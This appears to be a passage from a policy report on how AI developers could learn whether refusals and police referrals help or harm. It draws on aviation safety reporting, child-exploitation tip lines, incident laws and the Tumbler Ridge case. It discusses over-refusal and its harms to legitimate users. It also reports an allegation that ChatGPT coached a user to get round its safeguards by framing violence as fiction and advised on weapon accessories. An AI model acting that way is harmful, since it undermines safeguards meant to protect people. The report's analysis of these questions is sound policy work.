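A hospital nurse asks the standard question, and Maria explains that Claude declined to answer. The nurse records the two medicines, the name of the chatbot, the approximate date of the refusal and how ill Maria became.

The hospital then removes identifying details. US rules let it share health data without the patient's permission if it first removes 18 kinds of identifier, including any date more precise than a year. But Anthropic rewrote Fable 5's biology classifier partway through 2026, so the year alone wouldn't show which version was involved. The hospital might be able to keep the month if a qualified expert certifies that the risk of identification is very small. Otherwise, it would need Maria's written permission.

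The hospital sends the report to an independent host. If Anthropic received it directly, someone there could search the logs for refused questions about lithium from that month and find Maria's account. The host also checks for duplicates, since a poison centre may have reported the same illness. Unless the danger is urgent, the host waits until it has several similar reports before telling Anthropic about any of them.

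The host can match the report to a refusal rule without looking for Maria's conversation. It uses a dated list of the developer's rules to find the one that applied, then asks an archived copy of the model a generic version of her question. Because refusals are partly random, the host asks perhaps 100 times. If the model refuses 90 times, the rule probably explains what happened to Maria. If it refuses twice, something specific to her conversation may have caused the refusal, and changing the rule might not help others. The developer would have to keep old versions of the whole system, because testing the current version could be misleading. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026) lists data updates and retraining among the points where an AI system can go wrong.

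Finally, the developer tells the host what it found, and the host passes the answer to the hospital. The developer might have added a poison centre's number to such refusals, or it might have changed nothing and explained why. Either answer is better than silence, which health professionals gave as one reason for not reporting side effects.

### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

Aviation has run a confidential reporting system with an independent host for 50 years. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport near Washington hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines. NASA's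 *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) describes how that gap led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which began operating in April 1976.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, pays for the system, but NASA runs it. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, quotes the FAA's reason, which was that its power to punish people would discourage them from trusting the programme. NASA has no such power over pilots or airlines.

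Anyone, including pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew, can file a report with NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts with aviation experience screen each report within five working days. If something is unclear, an analyst may phone the reporter, whose name and contact details are on a strip at the top of the form. NASA then returns the strip as proof of filing, removes other identifying details and destroys the original report.

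According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), NASA had never breached confidentiality. But if a report describes a crime or an accident, NASA passes it to the authorities with the names included.

The FAA also offers limited immunity to pilots who report incidents to NASA. If it learns of a violation from another source, it may still make a formal finding against the pilot, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. The immunity applies only if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The pilot must also have gone five years without another violation and have filed the report within 10 days.

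NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. Most no longer come directly from individuals. NASA's 2025 *Supporting Statement* estimated that airlines would forward 85% of about 126,000 ASRS reports a year from their own reporting systems. Processing all the reports costs about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 each.

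NASA publishes a searchable database of selected reports and a monthly newsletter, *CALLBACK*, that recounts incidents and their lessons. When a report describes a fixable hazard, NASA alerts whoever has the authority to fix it. In one case, controllers renamed the navigation point KLINE because it sounded like KLYNE, another point nearby.

Alerts are rare and often lead to no action. In February 2026 NASA received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* (2018) lists how recipients responded to alerts between 2008 and 2017. In 20% of cases they acted because of the alert, and in another 13% they had started to act but not finished. In 17% they disputed the facts, and in 15% they said the alert contained too little information. A developer that received similar alerts about refusals would probably dispute some of them too.

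### Why ASRS counts are not rates

The programme received about 400 reports a month in its early days and now receives about 10,000. That increase doesn't measure how much the danger of flying has changed. The FAA warns users of the data that NASA doesn't investigate most reports and that many similar events go unreported. Some people don't know about the system, and some groups of aviation workers may be much more motivated to report than others. The FAA therefore advises against using the reports to determine trends, but considers them very effective for identifying hazards.

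NASA began a separate project in 1997 to measure how often aviation safety events occurred. It surveyed aviation workers about these events, whether or not they had reported them. According to the GAO, the US government's audit agency, NASA expected the survey to become permanent, but the project never met its goals. A developer would likewise need both partners' reports to reveal problems and a random panel to measure how common they are.

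NASA also acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. An accident that didn't happen leaves no record. Similarly, a refusal that prevented an injury looks like any other refusal.

### Which parts would work for AI

An independent host would also work well for reports about AI refusals. It should have no power to punish anyone who reports and no financial interest in a particular refusal rule. A university or public-health agency could do the job, though it would need access to archived models. Destroying the original reports would also protect people if a court later ordered the host to hand over its files.

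Limited immunity is harder to copy because the people who would report on AI have different fears. A pilot worries about losing a licence, and the FAA can promise not to suspend it. A nurse worries about professional blame and breaking patient confidentiality. A chatbot user who took illegal drugs may worry about the police or losing her account. Developers worry mainly about lawsuits from the people harmed, and a regulator can't waive their right to sue.

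Reporters also differ in what they know about an incident's cause. A pilot who descended too early was there, has expert knowledge and may know why it happened. Neither Maria nor her nurse can tell whether a classifier, the model's training or chance caused the refusal. A developer's own engineers are more like the pilot, so a system that accepted reports only from partners would miss some of the most useful explanations.

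Near misses are also less obvious with chatbots. The United crew knew they had almost hit a mountain, but a person who got the wrong advice and came to no harm may never find out. A proposal in Independent Australia for a national register of AI near misses defines them as cases in which a person, a safeguard or an accident prevented the full harm. By that definition, a pharmacist who stopped Maria from taking the painkiller after Claude had refused to answer her question would have seen a near miss. Pharmacists could report such cases without waiting for anyone to fall ill.

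ASRS excludes accidents, which the National Transportation Safety Board investigates separately. Outcome feedback is largely about injuries, so a system modeled on ASRS would leave out much of what developers need. Developers would also need a way to investigate serious injuries in depth, with the patient's permission.

The practice of publishing lessons would be easy to copy, though some lessons might teach people how to get around safeguards. Anthropic withheld some clusters from its outside researchers for this reason. A newsletter about harm caused by refusals would carry less risk, because it would rarely need to describe how anyone got around a refusal.

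### The CyberTipline

AI developers already report suspected child sexual exploitation to a partner in large numbers. US law requires companies to tell the CyberTipline when they become aware of suspected child sexual abuse material, online enticement or child sex trafficking on their services. OpenAI submitted 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025 and, according to its *Trust & transparency* page, 126,597 in the first half of 2026, an increase of 69%.

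This increase doesn't show that abuse grew by 69%, because OpenAI may file several reports about the same user or image, and the number also depends on how many people use its products and how well it detects abuse. A report may contain details about the user and the child as well as the material itself. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* explains that the company reports requests as well as uploads, so a request that the model refused can still lead to a report.

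Many reports from the technology industry are of little use. Amazon sent more than 1.1 million of the 1.5 million reports involving generative AI that NCMEC received in 2025, after finding suspected abuse material in AI training data. These reports contained no information that could help find an offender or a victim. NCMEC also named 12 companies, including Character.AI's parent company and xAI, whose reports mostly lacked enough detail to show where the offence took place. NCMEC notifies companies about such problems, and reports from Amazon, xAI and the dating app Grindr improved in early 2026.

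This feedback is about the quality of reports. NCMEC also sends companies *hashes*, digital fingerprints that help them recognise known abuse images, and had shared 12.1 million with 78 companies by the end of 2025. It issued more than 172,000 notices that year asking companies to review or remove content. But its account of what it sends companies does not mention telling them whether police found the child or arrested the suspect.

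A developer therefore learns how to detect more abuse and write better reports, but not whether its refusals stopped anyone. Police couldn't share much during an investigation, and telling a company about an individual child could harm the child further. A yearly total would be safer. For example, NCMEC could tell a company that files many reports that 300 of them had led to arrests, though that number would depend partly on how many reports the police had time to investigate.

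### Lantern and the Frontier Model Forum

Companies also share information with one another. The Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against online child sexual exploitation, launched a programme called Lantern in 2023. Participating companies exchange "signals", such as usernames, email addresses and hashes, about suspected offenders. A signal isn't proof, and each company has to investigate it under its own rules. During a pilot, the file-storage company Mega shared links that it had removed from its service. Meta used them to find and remove more than 10,000 Facebook and Instagram profiles, pages and accounts.

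Lantern can reveal something close to displacement, because a company can learn that a person it banned is active elsewhere. It does this by sharing details that identify people, which may be justified for child abuse but would be a serious intrusion for someone who had only asked another chatbot about lithium. A company's removal of an account also doesn't show whether a child is safer.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs a narrower exchange. In March 2025 its member firms signed a voluntary agreement to share information about severe risks. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as participants in the pilot. Participants can share information about vulnerabilities (such as ways to get past a model's safeguards), threats to the models themselves,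 and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes.

The Forum reports that sharing led to concrete safety improvements in its first year but gives no examples. A jailbreak found at one company could well help another tighten its classifier. But none of the three categories covers people harmed because a model refused to help, and the CyberTipline and Lantern have the same gap. Developers therefore regularly receive reasons to refuse more and hardly any to refuse less, even if refusing too much does as much harm as refusing too little.

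### What the law requires in December 2026

California and New York have passed laws that require developers of the most advanced models to report certain incidents. The EU's AI Act has separate reporting duties for high-risk systems and for the most powerful general-purpose models.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Harm from a "catastrophic risk"; death or injury after theft of a model or loss of control over it; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, a suitable authority such as the police | Exempt from public-records requests; anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 |
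| New York, RAISE Act (takes effect in January 2027) | Broadly the same events as in California | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Broadly follows California's approach |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (Article 73) | A "serious incident", including a death, serious harm to health, or a breach of rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread breach or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The market surveillance authority in the country where it happened | Authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
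| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk (Article 55) | A serious incident involving the model | "Without undue delay"; the EU's voluntary code of practice sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The same confidentiality rules |

The duty for high-risk systems has little practical effect yet, because the EU has postponed its high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). High-risk uses include screening job applicants, but a general chatbot will often fall outside the category. The duty for general-purpose models has applied since August 2025.

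Maria's illness would not trigger a report in California. A catastrophic risk there involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's control. Refusals do none of these things, so the harm they cause would be exempt even if it affected thousands of people.

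The EU's definition is much broader. It covers even a single death that an AI caused "directly or indirectly". A lawyer could argue that a refusal contributed indirectly to Maria's illness, but the law refers to an "incident or malfunctioning", and a model that refused as its developer intended has not obviously malfunctioned. The developer would also have to learn of Maria's illness and find a reasonable likelihood that the refusal contributed to it.

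From July 2027, California's law on companion chatbots will require operators to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. The law doesn't require anyone to find out whether those users contacted the services.

A legal duty to report also doesn't ensure that anyone learns from the reports. In assessing incident reporting, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) considers not only whether a reporting law exists but also whether the rules cover near misses and whether officials have published records of handling specific incidents. The Frontier Model Forum similarly warns that a mandate to report does not create the capacity to respond. It also argues that near misses belong mainly in voluntary channels, because a broad legal duty would produce so many minor reports that serious cases would be hard to find. This position suits its members, who would have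 to file the reports, but the concern is reasonable given how many uninformative reports NCMEC receives.

### Public databases and proposals for confidential reporting

Anyone can report an incident to a public database. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compared two such databases, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, which contained 657 and 905 incidents in May 2024. NASA now receives about that many aviation reports in three days. Neither AI database offered any incentive to report.

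*Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that existing AI incident databases rely on media coverage because they cannot guarantee confidentiality by law. It proposes a federal hub modelled partly on the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The hub's form would accept detailed information but require very little, and reporters could reveal their identity to the hub's staff alone.

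In August 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group that includes Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which it is developing. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would disclose certain mishaps involving AI agents and keep detailed records of what went wrong. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* describes confidential reports of incidents and near misses, notices to affected organisations, and recommendations based on recurring failures. Cybersecurity Dive reports that members would have to meet deadlines, such as notifying customers within 72 hours.

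SAFE covers security incidents, such as an agent damaging a company's systems. It would not collect reports like Maria's, but many objections to SAFE would also apply to a system that did.

### Objections and replies

Developers' lawyers may object that an injury report is evidence for a lawsuit. *Beyond Training* (2026) summarises a proposal by the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis to separate incident reporting from liability under the EU AI Act and set up independent investigators. Wrongdoers can still be held responsible under such a system, as they are in aviation. The FAA usually can't use a pilot's report to NASA as evidence, but it can act on what it learns from other sources. An AI law could similarly keep a developer's report out of court while letting Maria sue using her own records. The developer would still face some risk, because an investigation prompted by the report might lead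 her lawyers to evidence they would otherwise have missed.

European aviation combines a legal duty to report incidents with protection for the people who report them. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points to an EU regulation that requires de-identification and a "just culture", in which people aren't punished for honest mistakes, and suggests a similar approach for the AI Act. These rules protect individual employees, which is easier than protecting a company from its customers' claims.

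Trade secrets are a more manageable problem. *Beyond Predictable Paths* warns that companies may report less if they fear exposing their technology. But a useful report about a refusal needs to give the version of the rule and what happened to the person, which it can do without revealing how a classifier works. A host that tests archived models would see more, so its staff would need to sign confidentiality agreements.

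Medical confidentiality creates a harder trade-off. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends that standard reports avoid free text and use categories broad enough to contain many cases each. This would protect Maria, but it would exclude reporters' own accounts, which NASA considers an exceptionally rich source of information. A nurse who could choose only "medicine question, refused, hospital" couldn't explain that Maria had misread the refusal as a sign that the combination was safe. As one compromise, the host's analysts could read the full account, phone the nurse if necessary, and pass on only the categories and a short lesson. They could then destroy the account, as NASA does.

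Reporters could also abuse the system. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that attackers might submit false incidents to distract regulators from real ones. A fixed group of partners would be less vulnerable to this than an open form, because a host can recognise a partner such as a hospital and question its staff.

Finally, the companies that run a reporting system might use it to protect themselves. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, a pilot compares SAFE with ASRS and objects that SAFE would publish findings only "subject to safety considerations", a condition that could become an excuse for hiding embarrassing ones. ASRS keeps individual reports confidential but makes its database and newsletter public. The Linux Foundation replies that SAFE is an unfinished draft and that researchers and others can help shape it.

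That invitation will matter only if outsiders get real authority. For reports about refusals, the host could decide what to publish, and developers could comment on factual errors and dangerous details but not veto publication. Hospitals and patients' groups should have seats on the body that oversees the host. A committee of only developers would have little reason to look for people like Maria, whose illness no law requires developers to report.

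## What do referrals to the police show about learning through monitoring?

Unlike an independent host studying Maria's illness, police need to know who someone is to stop them from carrying out a planned attack. Developers therefore monitor conversations for signs of violence and sometimes give a user's identity to the police. Such a *referral* is the opposite of private feedback, because someone has to read the conversation and name the user. Referrals could also teach a developer which conversations lead to violence, but only if the developer finds out what happened next.

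### From an automated flag to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the company's process. Automated systems, including classifiers, look for possible threats in what users write and how they behave. When they flag a conversation, trained reviewers examine it along with the surrounding messages and any pattern over time. The reviewers can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation, in which staff assess the risk against structured criteria. Users can appeal a ban.

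OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It may do so even if the user has not mentioned a target, a weapon or a date, because someone may plan an attack without telling a chatbot all the details. Mental-health and behavioural experts help to assess difficult cases. For suicide risk, OpenAI relies mainly on ChatGPT to point the user to a crisis line or emergency help. In rare cases OpenAI may also alert parents who have linked their account to their teenager's.

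The policy doesn't define how likely an attack must be to count as credible, or how soon it must be to count as imminent, so careful reviewers could easily disagree about the same conversation.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. About a dozen employees debated whether to act on the posts, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Standard. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. 1News (2026) reported that the company's threshold for telling them at the time was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and that it had not identified credible or imminent planning.

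On 10 February 2026 the same user, by then 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a secondary school, and then herself. After learning of the shooting, OpenAI employees contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). OpenAI's vice-president of global policy told Canadian ministers in a letter that the company had found the shooter's second account only after her name became public (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI's system for catching banned users who came back had missed her.

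Banning a user is like refusing all of her requests at once, and displacement can undermine both. In this case, the user didn't even have to switch to another company's chatbot.

OpenAI learned the outcome because the mass shooting made international news. If the shooter had instead injured one relative and the local paper had not named the shooter, the company might never have connected the injury with an account it had banned eight months earlier.

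In September 2026 the magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised her to get round its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) notes that the Mother Jones article does not describe its sources. Joveski (2026), in *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*, covers the further allegation that ChatGPT advised her on assembling and using 3D-printed weapon accessories. If these allegations are true, OpenAI's refusal rules failed as well as its referral rule. If ChatGPT gave the advice through her second account, rather than before the ban, then the ban also failed to cut off the help.

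### What OpenAI changed

In a letter dated 26 February, O'Leary said OpenAI would refer the banned account to the police if it discovered the account today. The company had made its criteria more flexible "several months ago", with advice from mental-health, behavioural and law-enforcement experts. It now promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and periodic checks of its automated systems' thresholds.

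Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that OpenAI did not answer questions about exactly when the criteria changed. The date matters because "several months ago" suggests the change came before the shooting. If so, the shooting did not prompt the new criteria, and applying them to accounts OpenAI had already banned might have led to a referral in time.

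It is also easy to write a rule that catches a case whose ending is already known, but harder to tell how many other people the rule would send to the police. Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, wanted the company to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year, which could have shown how many. If OpenAI did this and found 2,000 users who met the new criteria, none of whom had gone on to hurt anyone, the new rule would look much less accurate than it does from Tumbler Ridge alone.

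Such a review would reduce users' privacy, because OpenAI could reassess a year of flagged messages only if it had kept them that long, along with enough information to identify the people who wrote them. Anthropic's 30-day retention period for its most capable models would be far too short, unless the company kept flagged conversations for longer.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. By then, the family of a seriously injured girl had sued the company for negligence (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). The Next Web (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's changes were voluntary and reversible, and that Canada had no law requiring AI companies to report threats. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, argued that companies should not set their own reporting thresholds when they face no apparent consequences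 for missing them, and called for one national standard.

A common standard would at least let outsiders compare companies. But it could increase mistaken referrals if it penalised only missed cases. A company that fails to report a future killer may be sued and have to apologise publicly, while few people will hear about a harmless user visited by the police.

### More than 200 referrals in three months

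On 30 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. It added that referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots".

OpenAI announced new refusal rules in the same post, which Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks*. ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their reason for asking and even if the information is available elsewhere online. It will not reconstruct how an attacker obtained weapons, for example, but it will still discuss the effects on victims and how to recognise warning signs. Users whom OpenAI believes to be under 18 will get no practical information about weapons or security systems, even if they show no violent intent. ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat when someone seems fixated on violence,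 and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly.

OpenAI knowingly accepts some over-refusal under these rules. A historian who asks how an attacker got a rifle will get less help, and so will a teenager with an innocent question about a burglar alarm. That may be justified if the limits prevent even one attack, but we can't tell from the number of referrals whether they will. Mass attacks are so rare that no trial of the kind described earlier could detect a difference. OpenAI could more realistically measure how much the limits hinder legitimate users, by asking a sample of users what they needed the information for and whether they found it elsewhere.

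OpenAI also promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026. It will explain how the company detects and responds to violence, with anonymised examples and "relevant data". Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI has not listed the metrics it will publish, so it can decide which data are relevant.

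### What the number leaves out

OpenAI did not disclose how many conversations or users it had screened, how many referrals led to arrests or charges, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. Without these figures, readers cannot tell whether the 200 referrals came from a very good system or a very bad one. The table compares two invented companies.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
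| People referred to the police | 200 | 200 |
| Of those, people who would have attacked someone | 150 | 5 |
| Of those, people who would not have | 50 | 195 |
| People who would have attacked someone but were never referred | 50 | 995 |
| Share of referrals that were correct | 75% | 2.5% |
| Share of would-be attackers referred | 75% | 0.5% |

Both companies could truthfully announce 200 referrals, and both could find two or three alarming cases to describe in a press release.

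False alarms are hard to avoid when a system screens so many people. O'Leary's letter mentions hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users. Suppose there are 500 million, and that OpenAI's whole process, including human review, wrongly refers only one harmless user in five million each quarter. Even that very low error rate would produce 100 mistaken referrals, half of the total.

If OpenAI keeps ordinary records, it already has some of the missing figures. It would know how much it screens, how many flags its reviewers dismiss and how many bans it reverses on appeal, and it could publish these numbers without affecting anyone's privacy. A high rate of dismissed flags would suggest that the classifier often raises false alarms, although reviewers can be wrong too.

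OpenAI would have to get the results of referrals from the police, who could report each year how many cases they closed without action, how many led to a welfare visit, and how many ended in a charge, a conviction or an acquittal. These totals need not name anyone. A category with only a few cases might still identify a person whose arrest was in the news, so OpenAI could combine figures from several countries or add a little random noise to the totals.

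Harm that nobody flagged is the hardest to count. If one user in a million were dangerous, reviewers reading a random sample of conversations would have to invade the privacy of a great many harmless people to find a single missed case. Sampling conversations that scored just below the classifier's threshold instead would reveal near misses, but not attackers who wrote nothing suspicious or never used the product for planning.

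Police could also help by telling the company when a violent suspect turns out to have used its chatbot. Some of this information may already reach OpenAI through legal demands for data. For the first half of 2026, OpenAI's transparency page lists 146 government requests for the content of users' conversations or files, 620 for other account data, and 28 emergency requests. If OpenAI also published how many of these requests concerned violence, and how many of the users in those cases its own systems had already flagged, outsiders would get a rough idea of what the systems miss. It would only be rough because police investigate only some crimes and don't always think to ask about a chatbot.

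### An arrest is not an averted attack

OpenAI linked to two news reports to support its claim about disrupting plots. One was about a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. OpenAI passed information about him to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice, and he was arrested.

BBC Mundo's *Le dijo a ChatGPT que quería matar a su hijo* reports that a man exchanged messages with ChatGPT for almost two months, which police describe as plans to kill his eight-year-old son, attack other people and then take his own life. In one message he wrote that he had offered someone 50,000 to kill him and the boy, and that the person had refused because the victim was a child. In another he asked where his desire to kill people came from. If the offer was real, he had already taken a step towards murder. But he could also have asked about his desire to kill because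 he was frightened and wanted help.

He spent 54 days in custody and was released in August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. *ChatGPT konuşmaları FBI'ı harekete geçirdi* (Demirel, 2026) attributes the release to delays in the investigation, so it doesn't imply that he was innocent. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies. Experts cited in *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (Diniz, 2026) also stress the need to examine the full context. The replies could show whether the chatbot encouraged him, misunderstood him or urged him to get help, which a developer reviewing its refusal rules would need to know as much as a court would.

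The OECD's database of AI incidents nevertheless records the case as a success. Its entry, *ChatGPT Alerts Authorities to Suspected Child Harm Plot in Brazil* (2026), says the alert led to the "prevention of potential harm", though the entry is AI-generated and the OECD does not treat it as its official view. A researcher who used such entries to count prevented attacks would be counting arrests, including any where no attack would have happened.

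The other report that OpenAI linked to was about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida, which appears to be the one in The Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*. A 25-year-old man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, and his plan included places she often went. After OpenAI reported him, he received eight years' probation and two years of electronic monitoring. This is better evidence than an arrest because the plan was specific and the case ended in a sentence, but it doesn't show whether he would have killed her.

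Anthropic also refers users to the police. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the arrest of a woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, who allegedly told Claude that she planned to "shoot up" a nearby sheriff's office. Anthropic's software flagged the chat, an employee read it, and the company judged the threat credible and informed the police. She faces a felony charge of making a written threat. A conviction would establish only that she made the threat, because the offence doesn't require proof that she would have carried it out. The sheriff said she had admitted using Claude like a "diary". People write violent thoughts in diaries without acting on them, but some attackers have also kept diaries.

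In all three cases the referral changed the outcome that a researcher would want to observe, and nobody can now find out what the person would have done if the police had not stepped in. This is the selective labels problem again. In addition, OpenAI learns what happens without a referral only when an attack becomes public, so it can be certain of the failures it knows about but not of the successes it claims. The Tumbler Ridge attack is likely to influence its decisions more than the harmless people it correctly left alone, however many there are.

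### When referral is justified

The man's former girlfriend in Florida had not agreed to take any risk, and she couldn't protect herself from a plan she didn't know about. This is the main argument for referral, and it is a good one. Private feedback can't replace referral, because a noisy monthly total might show that threats against former partners were becoming more common, but by design it could not lead anyone to her. A company also can't wait for proof that a person will attack, since only the attack itself would prove it.

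The argument supports a narrow exception for specific, imminent threats to others. It doesn't justify reading large numbers of conversations in the hope of learning more about violence, and a low threshold for referrals can also harm people. If the Brazilian farmer was not planning a murder, he lost 54 days of freedom because of what he typed. Eby said of Tumbler Ridge that "this could have been prevented", and he may be right, but we don't know what the police would have done with a warning in June 2025, eight months before the shooting, when OpenAI could identify no imminent plan.

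### Who stops talking

Wide monitoring may also discourage people who need help from seeking it. A man frightened by his own violent thoughts might want to describe them to a chatbot before telling a doctor, but may decide not to if he has read about the arrest in Bonita Springs. Lawyers call this a *chilling effect*, in which people avoid harmless or useful behaviour because they fear being watched or punished.

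The interviews by Tang and colleagues support this somewhat, since two of the 16 people were wary of what a chatbot or a crisis line might do with their information. But neither talked about a chatbot company calling the police or described a plan to hurt others. Their accounts make the fear plausible, but we can't tell from them how many people stay silent because of it.

The Florida case is weak evidence against a chilling effect. Wilkins writes that the woman apparently didn't know that Anthropic's employees could read her chats. Monitoring can't deter people who don't know about it, so any chilling effect may be small at first and grow as more arrests reach the news.

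If it does grow, a developer could mistake it for an improvement in safety, because fewer users would mention violence and the classifiers would flag fewer conversations. The most careful attackers might also be the first to switch to a service whose operator cannot read chats, or to a model they can run on their own computer. The developer would then be monitoring mainly people who were careless, impulsive or not dangerous.

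To test whether knowing about police referrals changes how openly users talk about self-harm or violent thoughts, a company could show a randomly chosen half of them a short, accurate notice explaining when it contacts the police, then compare how many in each half raise these subjects. The company would need only noisy totals for fixed categories, so nobody would have to read the conversations. The notice might even make people more open, because someone who fears that any mention of suicide will bring the police could learn that OpenAI's stated rule for referrals concerns harm to others. Comparing conversations before and after a widely reported arrest would be a poor test, because the news itself would prompt people to talk about violence.

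The logs would still omit anyone who had stopped using the chatbot. The developer could use an independent survey to ask former users whether they had wanted to discuss something with it but hadn't, and why. The developer should not ask what the subject was.

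## When should outcome evidence change a refusal rule?

A developer that has collected reports, surveys and partners' records still has to decide whether they justify changing a rule. For any kind of request, the basic test is whether answering does enough good to outweigh the extra harm it causes:

*answer if: expected benefit of answering > expected harm if answered − expected harm if refused*

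"Expected" means the average over everyone who sends that kind of request, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious injury counts as a ten-thousandth of an injury. The benefit covers things like less worry, a saved trip to the pharmacy or a headache treated sooner. It leaves out injuries that an answer prevents, because those already count as harm from refusing. To compare these benefits with injuries, someone has to decide how many saved trips are worth one injury, and data can't settle that.

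| Term | Evidence that can estimate it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of answering | Users' own reports of how they used an answer; thumbs ratings, but only weakly | People may be pleased with a wrong answer |
| Harm if answered | Measured outcomes among people who got an answer; partners' reports, for how serious the injuries are | Nobody has received an answer to the questions the model always refuses |
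| Harm if refused | Follow-up of a random sample of refused users, including what they did next | People rarely connect an injury with a refusal |

Yuan and colleagues measured something close to the harm terms when they tested OpenAI's models. A grading model rated each response on a four-level scale, from negligible to high, that combined the severity and likelihood of potential harm. But the grader estimated both from the text, and it didn't estimate how much harm a refusal would have done.

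### The medicine example with ranges

The earlier example assumed that answering harmed 5 people in 10,000 and refusing harmed 2. A real developer would have only ranges for these rates. The table gives invented ranges for three kinds of medicine question, measured in serious injuries per 10,000 questions. The benefit of answering uses the same unit, so a benefit of 1 means the developer values 10,000 answers as much as preventing one serious injury.

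| Kind of question | Harm if answered | Harm if refused | Benefit | Net effect of answering | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations that pharmacists consider safe | 0 to 0.5 | 1 to 4 | 0.2 to 1 | +0.7 to +5 | Answer |
| Combinations that are sometimes dangerous | 1 to 10 | 1 to 4 | 0.2 to 1 | −8.8 to +4 | Unclear |
| Doses far above the limit on the packet | 20 to 60 | 1 to 4 | 0.2 to 1 | −58.8 to −15 | Refuse |

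The developer can decide the first and third rows without knowing any of the rates precisely, because answering is better in the first row even in the worst case, and refusing is better in the third even in the best case. A developer that grouped all three rows as "medicine questions" would miss this, so dividing a category may be more useful than collecting more data about it.

The second row needs more evidence, and the developer can estimate its value in advance. Suppose the developer thinks that answering is equally likely to harm 1, 4 or 10 people in 10,000, and that refusing is equally likely to harm 1 or 4. It sets the benefit of answering at 0.5 on the same scale. On average, answering harms 5 people in 10,000 and refusing harms 2.5. After counting the benefit, answering is worse by 2, so for now the model should refuse.

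Suppose a study could reveal the true rate of harm from answering. There is a one in three chance that the rate is 1 per 10,000 questions, and the developer would then lift the refusal, preventing 2 injuries per 10,000 questions. At 20,000 questions a month, lifting it would prevent 48 injuries a year. Given the one in three chance of that result, the study would prevent an average of about 16 injuries a year.

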